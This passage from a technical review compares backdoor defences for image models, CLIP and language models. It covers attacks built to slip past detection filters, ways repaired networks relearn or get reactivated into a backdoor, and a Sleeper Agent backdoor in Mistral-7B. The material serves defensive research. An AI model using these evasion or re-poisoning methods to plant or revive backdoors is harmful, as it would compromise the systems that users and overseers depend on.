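CleanCLIP's results against BadCLIP show how much a baseline can vary. Singh and colleagues report two results on ResNet-50, one with their own settings and one with those of BadCLIP's developers. They also tested CleanCLIP on ViT-B/32, as did Zhang and colleagues. The results are in percent.

| Image encoder | Choice of CleanCLIP settings | ASR after CleanCLIP | Clean accuracy after CleanCLIP |
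|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BadCLIP's developers | 89.6 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Singh and colleagues | 40.1 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | Singh and colleagues | 19.6 | 55.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Zhang and colleagues | 89.70 | 57.55 |

The ResNet-50 rows are the clearest evidence that tuning matters. Changing CleanCLIP's settings more than halved its ASR and barely changed clean accuracy. With PAR, ASR on this model was 30.4%, which is 59 points lower than CleanCLIP's with the first settings and 10 points lower with the second.

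The two ViT-B/32 results differ by 70 points, but the poisoned models were trained differently. Singh and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of 400,000 pairs and used a learning rate of 0.00001. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs and used a tenth of that learning rate.

The repairs also differed. Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP for five epochs with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002, while Zhang and colleagues ran it for ten epochs with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000005. With 250,000 pairs, the first setup takes about 4,900 steps and the second about 39,000 smaller ones. The lower learning rate may have left more of the backdoor in place, as it did in tests with the stripe patch, but these results cannot separate its effect from those of the poisoning, batch size or number of steps.

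The choice of baseline also affects RVPT's headline result. The paper's abstract reports that ASR fell from 89.70% to 2.76%, but 89.70% is the ASR after CleanCLIP, not before any defence. RVPT might still have beaten a better-tuned CleanCLIP, but the gap could have been much smaller. On ViT-B/32, PAR's ASR against BadCLIP was only 1.4 points lower than CleanCLIP's (18.2% compared with 19.6%). That difference is smaller than the 3.1-point standard deviation across PAR's runs against the same attack on ResNet-50.

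A defence can also be at a disadvantage when used outside the setting it was designed for. RoCLIP protects CLIP while it trains from scratch on poisoned data, but Singh and colleagues adapted it to fine-tune a pretrained model. It reduced ASR for the stripe overlay to 7.0%, compared with 61.8% for CleanCLIP, but its clean accuracy was only 47.9%, compared with 53.1% for CleanCLIP. The better choice depends on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. A fairer comparison would tune each method over the same number of settings and plot ASR against clean accuracy.

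## Tests against hidden triggers, later fine-tuning and other kinds of model

A low attack success rate (ASR) straight after repair shows that the tested trigger now rarely makes the network predict the target class. The network may still retain what it learned about the trigger, and an attacker who planned for the defence might still get past it.

### Triggered features among clean ones

Many defences assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned images cluster apart from the target class's clean images in feature space. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack, because finding poisoned examples is otherwise ill-defined. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to design poisoned examples that violate it.

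*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks that alter only the training data: Adap-Blend, which uses an overlay as the trigger, and Adap-Patch, which uses small patches. Both discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so the features of a triggered image still reflect the image's content. The main tests used 150 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the training set.

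The team measured separation with the silhouette score. A point at an average distance a from its own group and b from the other group scores (b − a)/max(a, b). For example, a = 3 and b = 4 give 0.25. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. The average score for the target class was between 0.26 and 0.47 for six ordinary attacks, but 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch.

Four existing defences look for the poisoned cluster, delete its images and retrain the network. The table shows the ASR of the retrained networks, in percent.

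| Filter | Blend | Adap-Blend | BadNets | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
| Spectral Signature | 58.6 | 62.0 | 1.3 | 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 87.8 | 76.0 | 1.1 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 87.8 | 78.2 | 1.0 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 5.7 | 69.0 | 0.8 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters, removed 96.4% of the poisoned images for Blend but only 6.9% for Adap-Blend and none for Adap-Patch. The other three failed even against ordinary Blend at this low poisoning rate, so their failure against Adap-Blend provides little new information.

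Hiding the features had drawbacks for the attacker. Adap-Blend had a lower ASR than Blend even without a defence, and both attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images. A linear classifier trained on features labelled as poisoned or clean could still distinguish the two groups, so the poisoned features were hidden from these filters but not identical to clean ones.

### Which defences need a visible cluster

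Among the separation defences, CSC and DIFT depend most directly on poisoned images standing out. CSC nevertheless found most of the Adap-Blend images and removed the backdoor. This may be because it clusters features from the first ten epochs, whereas the filters above analyse a fully trained network. The number of poisoned images may also matter. In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues tested CSC at poisoning rates of 1% to 10%, or 500 to 5,000 images, and Qi and colleagues found that hiding works poorly with that many. Testing CSC with 150 poisoned images would help show whether the number matters.

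Hidden features can still affect defences that fine-tune on clean data, even though these defences do not search for a cluster. Qi and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data, then uses the copy to teach the original. ASR after NAD was 9.5% for Adap-Blend and 19.5% for Adap-Patch, compared with 4.9% for Blend and 3.1% for BadNets. NAD removed most of the backdoor in every case, but clean accuracy fell from about 91.5% to 81%.

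The size of the trigger affected Neural Cleanse's results more than the position of the features did. After unlearning with the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed, ASR was 2.2% for Adap-Patch and 72.4% for Adap-Blend. The pattern was similar for BadNets (1.7%) and Blend (87.5%).

The isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning found no poisoned images for either hidden attack. It did almost as badly on the ordinary attacks: 4.2% of the isolated images were poisoned for BadNets and 0.4% for Blend. The method isolates about 500 images, so with only 150 poisoned images in total, even a perfect search would isolate more clean images than poisoned ones.

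There is less evidence on methods that use clean data to push features, weights or scores apart. PGBD removed backdoors whose features the attacker had kept close to clean ones, though clean accuracy fell considerably with a WaNet trigger. FST was also designed for backdoor features that are mixed with clean ones, but in its case the attacker had not mixed them on purpose.

Mixing could either help or hinder such a repair. Suppose a sticker on a stop sign activates a feature that the network also uses to recognise clean speed-limit signs. Unlike a trigger-only feature, this one gets a gradient from clean data. But training with cross-entropy also tends to preserve it, because removing it would increase the loss on speed-limit signs. A repair that suppresses it anyway would reduce clean accuracy, as PGBD did with WaNet.

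### How fast a repaired network relearns the backdoor

Several of the researchers who developed FST later tested how long its effect lasts. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly trained repaired networks on a small set of images. Nearly all were clean, but a few carried the trigger and the target label.

Such data might plant a new backdoor in any network, so the team included two controls. One was a network that had never been poisoned. The other was a backdoored network after "exact purification", which fine-tunes it on real triggered images with their correct labels and so requires knowing the trigger. The table gives the ASR (%) before and after the extra training for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains on the reconstruction, and PAM is the paper's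 proposed remedy.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| FST | 0.78 / 100 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
| BTI | 1.08 / 100 | 0.00 / 99.80 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |
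| PAM | 1.14 / 3.90 | 1.67 / 2.69 | 1.24 / 3.31 | 4.92 / 8.31 |

FST had the lowest average ASR of all these repairs before the extra training, but that training restored almost all of the backdoor. The unpoisoned network was trained on the same images and learned very little from them, so the repaired network must have kept something that made relearning easy. At a poisoning rate of 1%, FST's ASR also rose sharply, from at most 1.48% to between 80.23% and 99.90%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ASR after the extra training was between 59.90% and 100%.

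FST's penalty on similarity to the original weights gave no protection here. FT-SAM has no such penalty, but its average ASR after the extra training was lower than FST's in all four of the main CIFAR-10 set-ups. With ResNet-50, for example, the averages were 57.3% for FT-SAM and 80.4% for FST. This may be because FST's penalty applies only to the final layer. If the earlier layers still respond to the trigger, a few triggered images are enough to reconnect that response to the target class.

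Min and colleagues also describe an attack that adds a small, computed disturbance to each triggered image without changing the repaired network's weights. It raised ASR by an average of 66 points on CIFAR-10. Preparing the disturbance involves a retrained copy of the repaired network, so the attacker needs its weights or a good substitute, although the paper describes the attack as needing only queries. When they prepared the disturbance against one defence and used it on networks repaired by other defences, average ASR was 32.1%.

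These tests are harsher than ordinary later use because the extra training data contain poison. They are relevant to a company that keeps fine-tuning a repaired model on data from users or the web, but they do not show that clean data would revive the backdoor. Some evidence suggests it can, since ASR on GTSRB rose again during clean fine-tuning with the two simpler repairs that preceded FST.

PAR's re-poisoning test shows that a second repair can work, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker can undo the first. A model can also be compressed after a repair, and conditional backdoors exploit this.

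### Training against the path back

To find out why exact purification lasted, Min and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of the backdoored network and those of each repaired network, measuring ASR along the way. With the ordinary repairs, ASR had climbed above 20% by the time the backdoored network made up half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored network made up about 80%. The ordinary repairs had moved the weights only just past the point where the backdoor fails, so a little more training could restore it.

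This is similar to what Wei and colleagues found when they extended the line from the backdoored network through a fine-tuned one, and it suggests that D3's larger movement might last longer. But the tests did not include D3, and FST's result shows that moving a few selected layers far from their original weights may not be enough.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tries to make the whole region around the repaired network safe. Let W be the current weights and W₀ those of the backdoored network. Each step computes the gradient of the loss at

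W + ρ (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖,

which is a point at distance ρ from W in the direction of the backdoored network, and then applies this gradient to W. If W₀ = (0, 0), W = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.5, the gradient comes from the point (2.7, 3.6). Suppose the backdoor no longer works at W but still works at that point. Ordinary training would find little left to correct, whereas PAM gets a large gradient and keeps moving.

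PAM trains on clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all correctly labelled. It therefore has no separation term, but it needs a usable reconstruction. The same reconstructed images gave no lasting protection in BTI's own repair. Combining them with sharpness-aware minimisation left ASR between 92% and 100% after the extra training. PAM's protection therefore seems to depend on the direction of its shift, towards the backdoored network.

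A larger ρ made the repair more durable but reduced clean accuracy. The figures below are percentages for the Blended attack, where clean accuracy was 94.77% before repair.

| Step size ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
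| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

When ρ is 0.3 or higher, the attack success rate (ASR) straight after repair is nearly the same at every setting, but the settings differ by almost ten points after the extra training. A defender who tuned ρ on the first measurement alone could easily choose too small a value.

The paper's summary is somewhat more favourable than its tables. The summary reports an average ASR below 4.5% on all three datasets after the extra training, with a loss of around two points in clean accuracy. In the tables, average ASR on Tiny-ImageNet is 7.48% and clean accuracy falls by 4.9 points. The main CIFAR-10 results also use different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack.

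### Language models: pushing outputs apart

The trigger for a backdoor in a language model can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. Two methods published at AAAI 2026 repair such models by fine-tuning, one with a separation term and the other by realigning internal features.

*DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, covers two older language models, BERT and BART, and two newer ones with about three billion parameters each, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. A detector first looks for inputs whose features lie unusually far from those of clean text or change unusually from layer to layer. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In BERT, clean and triggered texts were mixed together at layer 1 but formed separate clusters at layer 5.

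The repair then trains small added matrices while the model's own weights stay frozen. Its loss is

−λ₁ · KL(new model ‖ original model) + λ₂ · cross-entropy,

where the first part uses only the inputs that the detector flagged and the second uses clean text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original's. The term therefore separates outputs instead of features.

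The results are for SST-2, a set of positive and negative sentences from film reviews, with 20% of the training data poisoned. Each cell gives ASR and then clean accuracy after repair, in percent.

| Trigger | BERT | BART | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.64 / 88.96 | 3.84 / 91.27 | 1.43 / 91.98 | 0.22 / 91.21 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.22 / 90.17 | 2.19 / 90.94 | 0.00 / 90.06 | 0.00 / 83.53 |
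| Writing style | 5.81 / 90.06 | 3.18 / 91.71 | 0.00 / 90.61 | 0.00 / 87.26 |
| Grammatical pattern | 5.48 / 89.13 | 1.21 / 90.55 | 0.66 / 90.23 | 0.00 / 83.96 |

The repair worked even when the detector missed many triggered texts. With the grammatical trigger on BERT, the detector missed 44% of them, but ASR still fell to 5.48%. Without the separation term, ASR on BERT remained largely unchanged, so most of the reduction depended on that term. The comparison omits the models' clean accuracy before repair, which makes it hard to judge how much accuracy the repair lost, but the two figures below 84% for Qwen suggest that the loss was sometimes considerable.

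Hu and colleagues also trained backdoored BERT models to keep the features of triggered inputs close to those of clean inputs. The attack success rate after repair rose from 5.81% to 12.28% for the writing-style trigger and from 5.48% to 8.44% for the grammatical trigger. It stayed below 4% for the two simpler triggers.

SST-2 is an easy case for this loss because it has only two classes, so moving away from the wrong answer means moving towards the right one. If the original model gives a triggered negative review a probability of 0.99 for "positive", the divergence is 0 at the start, 1.61 when the new model lowers that probability to 0.5 and 4.50 when it lowers it to 0.01. With more classes, the divergence is largest when the new model puts all its probability on the class the original considered least likely, which may not be the source class.

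Another problem could arise when few inputs carry a trigger, because the detector's threshold allows it to flag about 5% of clean inputs by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 inputs carried a trigger, the detector would flag about 495 clean inputs and at most 100 triggered ones. The separation term would then mostly push the model away from its answers to clean text.

### Language models: realigning attention

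Jin, Li and colleagues worked with BERT, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*. They noticed that a trigger makes many attention heads focus on the same words. In a Llama2 model with a BadNets backdoor, the 99th percentile of the cosine similarity between heads was 0.91 on clean text and 0.99 on triggered text.

Their method labels a head as suspicious if its attention closely matches another head's and it strongly influences the loss. It then minimises

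Σ ‖A_h − A_safe‖²,

where A_h is the attention pattern of a suspicious head and A_safe is the average pattern of the safe heads. This pulls features towards a trusted reference, whereas a separation term would push them away from the original. Fine-tuning on clean text follows, with a low learning rate for the suspicious heads. The table gives ASR and then clean accuracy, in percent, for three of the tests.

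| Model and task | Before | Fine-tuning only | Alignment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment, BadNets | 99.67 / 92.65 | 53.37 / 92.39 | 18.36 / 83.39 | 11.23 / 91.09 |
| Llama2-7B, sentiment, BadNets | 88.73 / 86.91 | 56.17 / 85.08 | 23.41 / 80.15 | 25.61 / 85.19 |
| Mistral-7B, forced refusal, Sleeper Agent | 99.01 / 97.01 | 31.09 / 93.31 | 11.45 / 84.51 | 8.54 / 94.10 |

Alignment removed most of the backdoor, and fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy. But across all the models and tasks, ASR after the full method was still between 8.5% and 30.5%, which is high by the standards of image classifiers. Alignment also gives all the suspicious heads the same target, so high similarity between heads can no longer be used to detect the backdoor.

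The evidence on language models is thin. The largest one tested has about seven billion parameters, and the separation results come from a two-class task in which a fifth of the training data was poisoned. Neither paper tests whether the backdoor returns after later training. The two methods were also tested against mostly different attacks on different models, so their results cannot show whether separating or realigning works better.

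### What an adequate evaluation would measure

None of the four experimental studies above reports triggered accuracy, and the tests of FST, PGBD, PAR, RVPT and LMR each leave out other important measurements. An evaluation that supported a claim of removal would include at least the following:

- Triggered accuracy, compared with that of an unpoisoned network on the same images. If an unpoisoned network recognises 82% of stickered signs and the repaired one recognises 60%, the sticker itself does not explain the missing 22 points.
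- ASR at poisoning rates of 1% and below, with at least one attack designed to violate the defence's own assumption. Min and colleagues did not test relearning below 1% because most repairs fail there from the start, so the hardest cases are also the least studied.
- Clean accuracy and ASR on changed data, such as photographs from another source, drawings or classes absent from the repair set. For a model like CLIP or a general language model, this also means testing more than one task.
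- ASR after further fine-tuning, once on clean data alone and once with a few triggered examples. The useful figure is the difference from an unpoisoned network after the same training. For the Blended attack in the relearning test, that difference was 92 points for FST and −5 points for PAM.
- The accuracy of an unpoisoned network before and after the same repair, since a defender often cannot tell whether a backdoor exists. The Spectral Signature filter discarded 15% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and PAR cost an unpoisoned CLIP model more than five.

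The evaluators should also fix the defence's settings before they measure ASR, because a defender without the trigger has to do the same.
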